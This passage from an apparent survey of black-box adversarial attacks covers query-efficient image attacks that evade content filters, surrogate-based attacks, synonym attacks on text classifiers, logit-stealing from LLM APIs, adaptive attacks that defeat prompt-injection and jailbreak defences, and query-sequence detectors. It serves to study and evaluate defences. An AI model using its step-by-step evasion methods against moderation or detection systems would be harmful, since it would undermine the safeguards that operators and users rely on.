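Binary search halves the interval with each query, so about half of its queries are flagged. The attacker can instead start on the accepted side and move towards the original in small steps until the filter flags a picture. With 1,000 possible positions, binary search takes about ten queries, five of them flagged. The step-by-step search takes about 500 on average, but only one is flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues took the idea from a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking, using as few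 eggs as possible.

The new search helps only with measuring distances. A single check at the boundary has about an even chance of being flagged, whatever the attacker does. OPT gains a lot because it spends almost all its queries measuring distances, while HopSkipJump gains less because 93% of its queries are single checks. With the new search, OPT needed fewer flagged queries than the ordinary versions of Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump, even though those two attacks make fewer queries in total.

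For RayS, the redesign cut flagged queries by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5 and increased accepted ones by a factor of 2.1 to 3.4. The redesigned RayS also fooled a commercial detector of sexual images with 2.2 times fewer flagged queries than the original. The trade-off was much worse for HopSkipJump, where the redesign cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but increased accepted ones by a factor of 350 to 1,400. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that their ℓ2 attacks are worthwhile only if a flagged query is about 1,000 times as bad for the attacker as an accepted one.

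Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, argue that accepted queries are too expensive to ignore. Their example is X, which allows 2,400 posts a day and, they estimate, suspends an account after five to ten violations. If the limit is ten, an ordinary attack with half its queries flagged loses an account after about 20 posts. The redesigned HopSkipJump makes about a million accepted queries for every 100 flagged ones. The flagged queries use up ten accounts, and the accepted ones about 400 if the attacker opens a new account each time they reach the daily limit. On these figures, a flagged query uses up 240 times as much of an account as an accepted one, well below 1,000 times.

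Salmani and colleagues therefore let the attacker set the ratio between the weights of flagged and accepted queries, and minimise the weighted total. When searching for the boundary, they divide the interval according to that ratio instead of in half. If a flagged query has nine times the weight of an accepted one, the attacker tests a point one tenth of the way from the accepted side to the flagged side. If the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere in the interval, the test has a 10% chance of adding 9 to the total and a 90% chance of adding 1, or 1.8 on average. A test at the midpoint would add 5 on average, though it would also narrow the interval more. At a ratio of 1,000, the weighted total for a full binary search was about 2.5 times the total for their method.

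Salmani and colleagues also found a way to have fewer of HopSkipJump's random-direction queries flagged. The attacker moves the centre of the random directions slightly into the accepted region and gives the rare flagged answers more weight. If 90% of the pictures are accepted, each flagged answer counts nine times as much as an accepted one. Chen and colleagues used the same weights to correct for uneven answers, an imbalance that Salmani and colleagues create deliberately.

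These changes made little difference when a flagged query counted two or five times as much as an accepted one. At ratios of 100 and 1,000, the new gradient estimate alone reduced the median perturbation by about 40% for the same weighted query total. At ratios of 10,000 and above, all four attacks that Salmani and colleagues modified did better than the redesigned HopSkipJump, even when only flagged queries counted. The method assumes the boundary is nearly flat around the current picture and adds a setting the attacker may have to tune. The researchers tested it on general image classifiers, treating the original class as banned content, and not on a working content filter.

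## Combining a surrogate model with queries

An attacker can compute gradients on a surrogate model without querying the target, but those gradients may point the wrong way for the target. Hybrid attacks use queries to correct for this, and Suya and colleagues divide them into two main types. In the first, the surrogate gives an ordinary query attack a better starting point or more promising search directions. In the second, the attacker uses the target's answers to improve the surrogate, either by retraining it or by adjusting the weight given to each of several surrogates.

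### BASES: searching over weights

Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, left the surrogates unchanged and adjusted only their weights. Their attack, BASES, uses 20 image classifiers that anyone can download. Each has a weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. The attacker computes a perturbation that lowers the weighted total of the surrogates' losses:

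minimise Σ wᵢLᵢ(x̂), subject to ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε

In a targeted attack, the loss Lᵢ is surrogate i's highest score for any other class minus its score for the chosen class. This step takes ordinary gradient descent and no queries. The whole attack runs as follows:

1. Give every surrogate a weight of 0.05, compute the perturbation and query the target with the result.
2. If the attack fails, pick one surrogate. Make two versions of the weights, one with that surrogate's weight raised by 0.005 and one with it lowered by 0.005, and rescale both to add up to 1.
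3. Compute a new image for each version and query the target with both.
4. Keep the version that gives the lower loss on the target, and return to step 2 with another surrogate.

Suppose the attacker wants the target to label the cat photograph "fire engine", and the target's loss is 2.0 after the first query. Raising one surrogate's weight produces an image with a loss of 1.6, and lowering it produces one with a loss of 2.3. The attacker keeps the higher weight and moves on to the next surrogate.

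Testing all 20 weights in both directions takes 40 queries. Doing the same for every color value in a 224-by-224-pixel image would take 301,056. But a small search space is useful only if it contains perturbations that work, and a search over 20 random directions would probably find none. In BASES, every choice of weights gives a perturbation aimed at fooling 20 classifiers at once, and such perturbations often fool other classifiers too. The first query fooled VGG-19 on 54% of images and DenseNet-121 on 75.5%.

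Cai and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 1,000 images with an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255, or about 0.063. They allowed BASES 50 queries per image and the other attacks 500. TREMBA searches over the inputs of a neural network trained to generate perturbations, and GFCS follows the gradient of one surrogate at a time. The table gives success rates and mean query counts.

| Attack | Numbers to search over | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | ResNeXt-50 |
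|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREMBA | 1,568 | 89.2%, 92 queries | 90.5%, 70 queries | 85.1%, 100 queries |
| GFCS | 1,000 | 89.1%, 101 queries | 95.2%, 76 queries | 92.9%, 86 queries |
| BASES | 20 | 95.9%, 3.0 queries | 99.4%, 1.8 queries | 99.7%, 1.8 queries |

The mean query counts for BASES seem to cover only successful attacks. If each failure on VGG-19 counts as 50 queries, the mean rises from 3 to about 5, still far lower than for the other two. In untargeted attacks, BASES succeeded on at least 99.8% of images with a mean of 1.2 queries.

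The comparison with GFCS is fairer than the one with TREMBA, because BASES and GFCS had the same 20 surrogates, while TREMBA's generator was trained on only four. When BASES was also limited to four, it did better than TREMBA at low query counts, but TREMBA could reach a higher success rate with more queries.

Cai and colleagues also tried using the surrogates only to find a starting point. They computed a perturbation by weighting the surrogates equally and, if it failed, continued with Square Attack for up to 500 queries. On DenseNet-121, Square Attack succeeded on 33.9% of the remaining images, bringing the total to 83.8%, compared with 99.4% for BASES. However, 500 queries is a small budget for a targeted Square Attack, which needed a median of 2,859 queries on Inception v3 in Andriushchenko and colleagues' tests.

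### What the weight search contributes

With 50 queries, the attacker can adjust the weights only 24 times. Each adjustment changes one weight by about a tenth, so all the weights stay close to equal. Some of the improvement after the first query may therefore come from trying many slightly different perturbations rather than from finding better weights.

The label-only test supports this explanation. The weight search can't run on labels alone, so Cai and colleagues ran BASES on VGG-19, whose scores they could see, and saved the perturbation from each step. They then tried these perturbations one by one on a different target until one worked. They used the target's answers only to decide when to stop, so those answers had no effect on the weights. Even so, the attack fooled five of six classifiers on nearly all of 100 images.

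The exception was ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer, where the success rate rose from 18% on the first query to 63%. The surrogates included a smaller transformer of the same family, ViT-B/16, but most of the others were convolutional networks.

BASES also worked on Google Cloud Vision, although the attackers knew nothing about its model and the service's labels differed from the surrogates'. It changed the top label of 91 of 100 images with a mean of 2.9 queries, which would cost less than half a cent per image. SimBA used up to 5,000 queries per image on this service, but it had to remove the top three labels.

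Saving queries this way requires more computation. With 20 surrogates, preparing the image for one query took about 18 seconds on a single graphics card, so a typical attack takes up to a minute and one that uses all 50 queries takes 15 minutes. Suya and colleagues argue that evaluations should account for the attacker's computing time, which query counts leave out.

### PRGF, MCG and CISA

PRGF, from 2019, estimates the target's gradient from scores, as NES does, but mixes the surrogate's gradient for the current image into its random test directions. The attacker measures the target's slope along each mixture and combines the results into an estimate. Even a surrogate gradient with a cosine of only 0.1 to the true gradient would be about seven times as well aligned with it as the 50-direction NES estimate on Inception v3. If the surrogate's gradient doesn't help, the random parts still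 give a rough estimate. In Cai and colleagues' tests, PRGF succeeded on about 93% of images in untargeted attacks, with a mean of around 160 queries, but on almost none in targeted attacks within 500 queries.

MCG uses a generator, a neural network that takes an image and produces a perturbation for it. Before attacking a new image, the attacker adapts the generator to that image. They also retrain the surrogate on the target's outputs from earlier attacks so that it imitates the target more closely. The attacker then combines the adapted generator with an ordinary query attack. MCG combines both types of hybrid, since the surrogate guides the search and the target's outputs are used to correct the surrogate. An attacker with many images to get past the same target should benefit most, because each attack provides more data for retraining the surrogate.

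CISA is a label-only attack. It uses a surrogate to produce an image that fools the target, then reduces the perturbation as Boundary Attack does. It draws random changes according to how sensitive different parts of the image are to noise, and adjusts the step size based on the results of earlier queries.

### The ranking in BlackboxBench

BlackboxBench, the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, covers 29 query attacks (16 score-based and 13 label-only) and 30 transfer attacks. Each of its 14,950 evaluations tested one attack on one model under one setting. Transfer attacks accounted for 13,332 of these, mainly because each one needs testing on many pairs of surrogate and target models.

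The query attacks were tested on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 1,000 ImageNet images. On ImageNet, perturbations were limited to 0.03 under ℓ∞ or 3 under ℓ2, with up to 10,000 queries for an untargeted attack and 100,000 for a targeted one. The top-performing attacks below come from the main comparison, which used ResNet-50 as the target of the query attacks and as the main surrogate for the transfer attacks.

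| Type of attack | Best method | Uses a surrogate? |
|---|---|---|
| Score-based, random search | Square Attack | No |
| Score-based, gradient estimation | SignHunter | No |
| Score-based, combined with a surrogate | MCG | Yes |
| Label-only, random search | RayS | No |
| Label-only, gradient estimation | CISA | Yes |
| Transfer, untargeted | SIA | Yes |
| Transfer, targeted | Bayesian Attack | Yes |

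MCG was the best score-based attack overall, with PRGF close behind, and CISA was the best label-only attack. SIA makes a perturbation more likely to transfer by applying different transformations to different parts of the image while computing the perturbation. Bayesian Attack computes the perturbation on many variants of one surrogate.

The size of the permitted perturbation affects how much a surrogate helps. Zheng and colleagues' figures don't quite support their conclusion that MCG, PRGF, BASES and a similar method, CG-Attack, did better than the other score-based attacks at every perturbation limit. At the smallest limit, 1/255, MCG had the highest success rate, 31%, but Square Attack also reached 31%. At the largest, 32/255, every attack except NES reached 100%.

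They also combined transfer attacks in pairs. The best pair, SIA with an ensemble of five surrogates, had a mean success rate of 78.5% over 17 target models. But those 17 included the five surrogates, against which the attack was white-box. If it succeeded on every image against those five, its mean against the other 12 was about 70%.

For most query attacks, mean queries divided by success rate was highest against ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, and the transformer ViT-B/16. It was sometimes as high against Inception v3, and lower against ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the decision boundaries. They plotted each model's predictions on flat slices through the space of images and found that ResNet-50 and VGG-19 divided these slices into many small regions, so another class was often nearby. ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 had larger, unbroken regions.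 The plots suggest this explanation but don't establish it, because they cover only a few slices of a very large space.

With every method, the attack took many queries or failed on some images far from any boundary. Query counts varied greatly between images, but the ranking of the attacks hardly changed when Zheng and colleagues repeated the tests on five random sets of 1,000 images. Attacks were also less successful on images reduced to a lower resolution, which is consistent with the ℓ∞ limit making larger images easier to attack.

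The methods in BlackboxBench date from 2017 to 2023. The ranking therefore leaves out later attacks such as ADBA and DACES.

### Comparing attackers with the same resources

An attack with a surrogate may beat one without simply because its user has more to work with. To make such differences visible, Suya and colleagues sorted the 164 attacks in their survey, published from 2014 to 2023, by four aspects of what the attacker knows or can do:

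- whether the attacker can query the target before submitting the final input;
- whether the target returns only a label, the scores of the top few classes or all the scores;
- the quality of the data the attacker has at the start;
- the quantity of that data.

They consider access to models trained by others separately, because an attacker can download such models without having any data.

This classification showed that some published comparisons were unfair, because researchers had given an older attack less knowledge than their own. In one case, Suya and colleagues let the older query attack use surrogate models, and the newer attack's claimed advantage disappeared.

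Likewise, MCG's lead over Square Attack in the BlackboxBench ranking shows that a suitable surrogate is valuable, but not that MCG has the better search method. An attacker who has no surrogate should still compare only attacks that don't need one.

### How similar the surrogate must be

In Cai and colleagues' main tests, the surrogates included models closely related to each target: VGG-13 and VGG-16 for VGG-19, DenseNet-161 and DenseNet-201 for DenseNet-121, and ResNeXt-101 for ResNeXt-50. All the models were also trained on ImageNet. These results therefore don't show how well BASES would work against a model with a new design or private training data, although the test on Google Cloud Vision suggests it might work.

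A similar architecture is neither necessary nor sufficient for perturbations to transfer well between models. Zheng and colleagues tested transfer between all pairs of 12 models from four families. Perturbations transferred reasonably well within each family, but also transferred well between ConvNeXt, a convolutional model, and Swin, a transformer. The best predictor of transfer was how closely the perturbations that fool one model resemble those that fool the other. An attacker can't measure this resemblance for a target they have never queried.

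Transfer was also generally very poor between ordinary models and adversarially trained ones, whose training data included adversarial examples. MCG's success rate nevertheless fell by only 10–15% against the defences in the benchmark, which included adversarial training. Retraining the surrogate on the target's outputs may have helped.

Hundreds of ImageNet classifiers are free to download, but fewer models are available for other tasks. Cai and colleagues therefore list the need for a varied set of surrogates as a limitation. Black-box data poisoning also usually depends on a surrogate.

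### Contract And Conquer: a guarantee with conditions

An attacker without a suitable surrogate can train one on the target's answers. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, do this separately for each image they attack, and prove that under certain conditions the attack must succeed. It works as follows:

1. Take the 299 images closest to the original from a pool of 10,000, have the target label them, and train a small surrogate on these and the original.
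2. Compute an adversarial example on the surrogate with a white-box attack, and query the target with it.
3. If the target still gives the correct label, add the image and that label to the training set.
4. Shrink the search region to a small area around this image, retrain the surrogate and return to step 2.

The size of the new region is t times the distance between the last two images, with t set to 0.99. Let c be a lower limit on half the gap between the surrogate's highest and second-highest scores on its training images, and let γ be the most its scores can change per unit of change in the pixels. The attack then finds an adversarial example before round n, where n is the first round for which

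tⁿ⁻¹ε ≤ c/γ

By that round, the newest image is so close to the previous one that the surrogate must give both the same label. That label is wrong, because the newest image fools the surrogate. The surrogate has also learned to match the target's label for the previous image, so the target must have already given that image the same wrong label.

The proof assumes that every surrogate fits all its training labels with a gap of at least 2c, that its scores change at a limited rate, and that the white-box attack succeeds on it in every round, however small the region. The last assumption is very strong. Suppose the target is robust and labels every image within ε of the original "cat". Each surrogate is then trained to label the previous image "cat", and because its scores change at a limited rate, it gives the same label to every image in a small enough region. The white-box attack then fails,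 so the theorem doesn't guarantee an adversarial example for every model. Chistyakova and Pautov consider the assumption easy to check in practice, but also list reducing their dependence on it as future work.

The guarantee can also require more rounds than the query budget allows. Their experiments used an ε of 0.125. If c is 0.1 and γ is 8, the region has to shrink by a factor of ten, which takes about 230 rounds at 1% per round. They allowed 500 queries per image in most tests, and the first training set used 300 of them. They also computed ten adversarial examples per round for speed, so if each takes a query, the remaining 200 queries cover only about 20 rounds. They report neither c nor γ for their experiments, so it isn't clear that the guarantee ever applied within the budget.

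The attack found an adversarial example for all 100 images in every test. The table shows label-only results on ImageNet with about 500 queries per image. The GeoDA attack treats the decision boundary as nearly flat.

| Attack | Mean ℓ∞ perturbation, ResNet-50 | Mean ℓ∞ perturbation, ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Contract And Conquer | 0.153 | 0.165 |
| GeoDA | 0.180 | 0.190 |
| HopSkipJump (ℓ∞ version) | 0.361 | 0.563 |

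These perturbations are large, about three times the 0.05 limit common in tests of Square Attack. PAR, a label-only attack designed for transformers, did better on ViT-B under ℓ2, with a mean of 38.8 compared with 49.3. Chistyakova and Pautov didn't test BASES, MCG, CISA or any other attack that combines a surrogate with queries.

The reported perturbation sizes also don't match the stated limits. Contract And Conquer's mean on both models is above 0.125, though its proof assumes the attack stays within that limit. The paper sets Square Attack's limit to 32/255, also about 0.125, but reports perturbations of 0.25 for it.

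## Query attacks on text classifiers and language models

An attacker can raise a pixel value by 0.001 but can't change a word by a similarly tiny amount. Methods such as ZOO and NES, which measure how the score responds to tiny changes, therefore don't work on text. A text model turns words into numbers internally, but a black-box attacker can submit only words, so the attacker has to search among edits such as replacing, deleting or misspelling a word.

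The limit on the perturbation changes as well. A reader can't see a pixel change of 0.001 but can always see a different word. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, replace ε with four kinds of constraint:

- the text keeps its meaning;
- the edits introduce no grammatical errors;
- the edited text shares most of its characters with the original;
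- a reader wouldn't suspect that anyone had altered it.

The constraints on an attack depend on the attacker's purpose. Someone trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar, but someone distributing an illegal copy of a PDF doesn't need to hide the edits, because its readers know about them and don't mind.

### TextFooler: ranking words and replacing them

TextFooler, a score-based attack by Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, replaces words with near-synonyms. The attacker sets a minimum similarity s instead of a maximum perturbation:

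find x̂ with a label other than y, subject to Sim(x̂, x) ≥ s

To calculate Sim, the attacker uses a separate model that turns each text into a list of numbers, and takes the cosine between the two lists. The attacker runs this model themselves, so the check takes no queries. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn, query the target, and rank the words by how far the correct class's score falls. Leave common words such as "the" out of the ranking.
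2. For the highest-ranked word, list up to 50 words with the closest meanings and keep those that are the same part of speech.
3. Try each candidate in the text. Discard it if the similarity is too low, and otherwise query the target.
4. If any candidates change the label, use the one that keeps the text most similar to the original, and stop. If none does, keep the candidate that lowers the correct class's score most and return to step 2 with the next word.

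Suppose a sentiment classifier gives "The acting is superb and the story moves quickly" a score of 0.94 for "positive". Deleting only "superb" lowers the score to 0.61, deleting only "quickly" lowers it to 0.85, and deleting any other single word leaves it above 0.90. The attacker therefore targets "superb" first.

| Word replaced | Candidate | Score for "positive" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | excellent | 0.95 | discard |
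| superb | magnificent | 0.88 | discard |
| superb | terrific | 0.71 | keep |
| quickly | rapidly | 0.62 | discard |
| quickly | swiftly | 0.55 | discard |
| quickly | hastily | 0.44 | keep and stop |

This takes 16 queries: one for the original, nine for the deletions and six for the candidates. The classifier now labels the sentence negative. But "hastily" suggests carelessness, so the new sentence is also less favourable than the old one.

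### Accuracy and queries

Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler on 1,000 texts from each dataset. The table shows the results for BERT, a pretrained language model that they had trained further for each task.

| Texts | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, one sentence | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| Film reviews, full length | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
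| Yelp reviews | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| News, by topic | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| News, real or fake | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

The attack takes between five and just over eight queries per word of text, including one to rank the words. The ranking makes the attack more effective. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy on the one-sentence reviews fell only to 68.3%.

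Transfer attacks did much worse on the full-length film reviews. Texts that fooled one of three models fooled another only 10–25% of the time, and these models misclassify about one review in ten without any attack. On a task with much shorter texts, judging whether one sentence follows from another, attacks transferred 32–51% of the time.

### Whether the meaning survives

Jin and colleagues asked people to check 100 of the altered film reviews. The judges labelled them with the same sentiment as the originals in 92% of cases and rated their similarity at 0.91 out of 1. The researchers acknowledged some errors, such as "testify" replacing "shows" in a sentence about a man showing someone ransom money.

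Morris and colleagues thought that asking about "similarity" was misleading, because two sentences that differ by one word can seem similar even if they mean different things. They asked instead whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, below the 4 that the researchers considered necessary. One text changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which BERT reasonably labelled negative. A grammar checker found that half of TextFooler's texts had more errors than the originals.

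They then added the grammar checker to the search and raised the minimum similarity for words and sentences until people agreed, on average, that the meaning was the same. These changes reduced TextFooler's success rate from 86.6% to 10.6% on one-sentence film reviews and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp reviews. At the 10.6% rate, BERT would still classify about 77% of the film reviews correctly, compared with 86% before the attack.

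Loose constraints also explained why TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than that of GeneticAttack, an earlier method that combines and mutates altered texts. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches TextFooler's constraints, GeneticAttack succeeded on 95.0% of reviews and TextFooler on 91.1%. TextFooler's advantage was that it needed far fewer queries, a mean of 77 compared with 3,226 for GeneticAttack.

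Later studies mostly support the criticism. Crowdworkers in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) generally disagreed that the substituted words preserved the meaning. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found that four common ways of choosing substitutes produce many words that are ungrammatical or change the meaning. One cause is that a word with several senses has different synonyms for each.

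*Double Perturbation* (2021) reports more favourable results, but it tested a different attack and checked whether meaning was preserved only by asking people about sentiment. A synonym substitution left the sentiment unchanged for 85% of original sentences and 71% of sentences that the attack had constructed. Sentiment is easier to preserve than meaning, and an attacker who only wants a positive review classified as negative may not need to preserve anything else. TextFooler's original success rates therefore apply to an attacker who can tolerate odd wording and some change of meaning, and are weak evidence of whether BERT misclassifies true paraphrases.

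### When the classifier returns only a label

TextFooler's ranking fails without scores, because deleting a single word seldom changes the label. In the example, the first 15 of the 16 queries would have returned "positive", giving the attacker no reason to start with "superb" or to prefer "terrific" to "excellent". Saxena (2020) argues in *TextDecepter* that label-only access is the realistic setting for services such as toxic-content detection.

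As with images, the attacker can start from an input that the model already gets wrong. In *HQA-Attack* (2024), the attacker replaces words at random until the label changes, then puts back as many of the original words as possible. Suppose the classifier labels "The playing is terrific and the tale goes hastily" negative. The attacker restores "acting", "story" and "moves" one at a time, and the label stays negative. Restoring "superb" or "quickly" turns the label positive, so the attacker undoes those two changes. After five queries, not counting the search for a starting point, the attacker has reached the same sentence as the score-based attacker. They can then look for closer synonyms for the two words that still differ.

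Query budgets affect the ranking of these attacks too. *TextHacker* (2022) compared five label-only methods against BERT on film reviews. With up to 2,000 queries, the two general-purpose search methods (a genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimisation) did much worse than the other three. Their success rates rose rapidly as the budget grew but stayed below TextHacker's. *LBA* (2026), which saves queries by testing a random sample of the possible substitutions, reports better results than earlier label-only attacks on six language models and four datasets. A language model judged whether LBA's texts were comprehensible, which is weaker evidence than the human ratings that exposed TextFooler's problems.

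### What a language model's interface returns

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities. An interface may return only the text, or it may also return the log-probabilities (logarithms of the probabilities) of the few most likely tokens. If a user asks the model to label a review "positive" or "negative", an attacker can use these log-probabilities the way TextFooler uses a classifier's scores. An attacker who sees only the text is in nearly the same position as one who sees only a classifier's label.

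Providers restricted log-probabilities after researchers used them to steal part of a model. The attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) works because a model computes all its logits, about 100,000 for GPT-4, from a much shorter list of numbers. If that list had only two numbers, every set of logits would be a combination of the same two patterns, and a third set would add nothing new. By collecting sets of logits until new ones add nothing, the attacker learns the length of the list. The attacker can also use these sets to recover the model's final layer, apart from a transformation that the attacker can't determine.

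The interfaces returned log-probabilities for only about five tokens, but they also let users apply a "logit bias", which adds a chosen amount to a token's logit. The attacker could push any tokens into the top five and subtract the known bias afterwards, recovering four logits per query. Extracting the final layer cost $4 for OpenAI's ada model and $12 for babbage. Carlini and colleagues told the providers before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive.

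An attacker can still recover logits when log-probabilities are hidden, provided users can apply a bias to tokens. The attacker raises a token's bias until the model outputs that token, then infers its logit from the amount required. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times as many as with log-probabilities. An attacker who wants scores rather than the final layer could use the same method, with the same increase in queries.

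By 2026, many leading models returned no log-probabilities in normal use. OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* states that support for optional settings varies between models, particularly among newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. According to an error message quoted in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reasoning models do not support log-probabilities at all. But a developer in another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, obtained them from both models by switching reasoning off. OpenAI offers that option for GPT-6.1 Terra but not for GPT-6.1 Sol, so under the same rule Sol could never return them. In 2025, Microsoft listed log-probabilities and logit bias as unsupported for reasoning models.

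Anthropic and Google also accept requests in OpenAI's format. Anthropic's compatibility page, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the log-probability field as always empty. A reply to Jiri_Podivin's question on Google's developer forum, *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, confirmed that Gemini didn't yet support log-probabilities in that format. Google's own format may return more.

### Fixed and adaptive tests of defences

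Attackers often want more from a language model than a wrong label. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material the model will process, such as an email, to make the model act against its user's wishes. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get something the developer has prohibited. Developers often test defences against a fixed set of known attacks, but a defence that blocks those may fail against an attacker who adapts to it.

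In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed or adjusted for each defence. They used gradients, reinforcement learning, a genetic search in which a language model suggested the changes, and a competition with more than 500 people. Some methods needed full access to the model, while others used only its outputs. The table shows the success rates of the automated search against defences for prompt injection.

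| Defence | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Emphasise the user's task in the prompt | over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | over 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76% |

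Fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against the first two defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Adaptive attacks also defeated the study's two jailbreak defences.

Against MELON, the success rate rose from 76% to 95% when the attacker knew exactly how the defence worked. Against the detectors, the attacker saw confidence scores as well as decisions, and a real service might not reveal those scores. But in every scenario, at least one human participant succeeded, even with limited feedback. The automated search succeeded in 69% of a subset of those scenarios.

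Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with ample computing power because they were testing whether each defence could be broken at all. Their success rates therefore aren't comparable with those of image attacks limited to 10,000 queries, or with each other, because the benchmarks differed between defences. The researchers still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

*Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, presents a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which a language model plays the attacker and changes its approach after seeing the defender's earlier responses. On the first attempt, the attacker succeeded 0–1% of the time. A test limited to one attempt can't measure how much an attacker gains from seeing those responses.

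## Detecting query sequences and altering the returned scores

Query attacks depend on sending many similar inputs and getting unaltered outputs. The model's operator can therefore look for and reject series of similar queries, or return altered scores that mislead the attacker.

### How Blacklight recognises near-copies

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) detects similar queries to image classifiers. An attacker who wants a picture within ε of the original has to submit at least two pictures that are close together, and in practice submits thousands. Ordinary customers rarely submit pictures that similar.

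Comparing every new picture with millions of old ones pixel by pixel would be slow, so Blacklight compares short fingerprints:

1. Round every pixel value to a coarse scale, so that most small changes disappear.
2. Cut the list of values into segments and compute a hash of each. A hash is a short string of bits that is always the same for identical data and completely different if a single value changes.
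3. Keep a small selection of the hashes as the picture's fingerprint.
4. Compare it with the stored fingerprints, and flag the query if it shares more than a threshold number of hashes with any of them.

Suppose the defender rounds to the nearest multiple of 50, and a segment contains the values 98, 103, 149 and 201. Rounding gives 100, 100, 150 and 200. If the attacker changes the values to 101, 101, 153 and 196, rounding gives the same four numbers and therefore the same hash.

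Larger changes can break this match. Square Attack with ε = 0.05 moves every value by about 13 steps, which changes the rounded value of about a quarter of them, so its first query may not match the original photograph. But the next query differs from the first only inside one square, so most segments stay identical and the two queries match each other.

The hashes are one-way, so nobody can work back from them to the pixel values. Li and colleagues argue that even an attacker who knows the method therefore can't optimise a perturbation to disrupt the fingerprint. A million fingerprints, each made up of 50 hashes of 32 bytes, would take up 1.6 gigabytes, compared with about 150 gigabytes for a million uncompressed images of 224 by 224 pixels. The average search time doesn't grow with the number of stored queries, and the defender can clear the store every day or two.

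### How much of an attack it catches

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on models for several tasks, from handwritten digits to ImageNet. They used five attacks: the score-based and label-only versions of NES, Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump, and the score-based search ECO. Blacklight detected all five, usually within the first two to six queries. Boundary Attack took more queries to detect, but fewer than 40 on average.

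An attacker who is detected early may be able to carry on from another account, so Li and colleagues also measured what share of an attack's queries the defence flags. Blacklight flagged more than 90% for every attack except Boundary Attack. An earlier defence, Stateful Detection, flagged less than 2% on CIFAR-10, partly because it clears its history after each detection to save computation. When the defence rejected every flagged query and the attacker persisted, the attack never succeeded against Blacklight but succeeded 78–100% of the time against Stateful Detection.

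Blacklight was also tested against simulated attackers who learn the exact gradient from every query, which no real black-box attacker can do. It detected all the simulated attacks based on Carlini and Wagner's method and 81% of those based on projected gradient descent, which repeats small FGSM steps.

### Many accounts and long pauses

Blacklight compares each new query with all stored queries, regardless of which account sent them. An attacker who uses many accounts keeps access when the operator bans one, but Blacklight still matches similar images across accounts.

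An attacker can better avoid a match by spacing out the queries. If the defender clears the store daily, an attacker who sends one picture a day never has two in it at once. At that rate, an attack of 10,000 queries would take 27 years, but Square Attack, which needs a median of 11 queries on ResNet-50, would typically take 11 days. The defender can keep the history for longer, but Qin and colleagues object that storing and comparing the queries then takes a great deal of memory and computation.

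### Learning from rejections

An attacker can also make queries just different enough to avoid detection. Feng and colleagues (2023) tested defences that keep a query history against a method for doing this, called OARS (Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling). *Query Provenance Analysis*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024, a different group from the one behind Blacklight), explains how it works. The attacker learns from a rejection that the last two pictures were too similar, and can therefore find the detector's own decision boundary by binary search.

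Suppose an attacker estimates a gradient by adding noise of size 0.01 to a picture, and the defence rejects the copies. The attacker then tries 0.04, which passes, 0.02, which is rejected, and 0.03, which passes. The attacker uses 0.03 for the estimate and searches in the same way for the smallest step towards the original that the defence accepts. The attack works without knowledge of the hashes, because it needs only the decision to accept or reject.

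Before OARS, adaptive attackers rotated, shifted or brightened each picture they sent. This can hide the similarity between queries, but it also changes the model's output, so the attack often fails. OARS, by contrast, reached success rates of 99% or more. Lowering the match threshold isn't a good fix, because the attacker can search for the new threshold while the defence flags more innocent customers, such as one whose camera submits a nearly identical frame every second.

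### Query Provenance Analysis: looking at the whole sequence

Li, Zhang and colleagues' own defence, QPA, examines how the queries in a group relate to one another. It represents each query as a point in a graph and links it to the most similar earlier queries.

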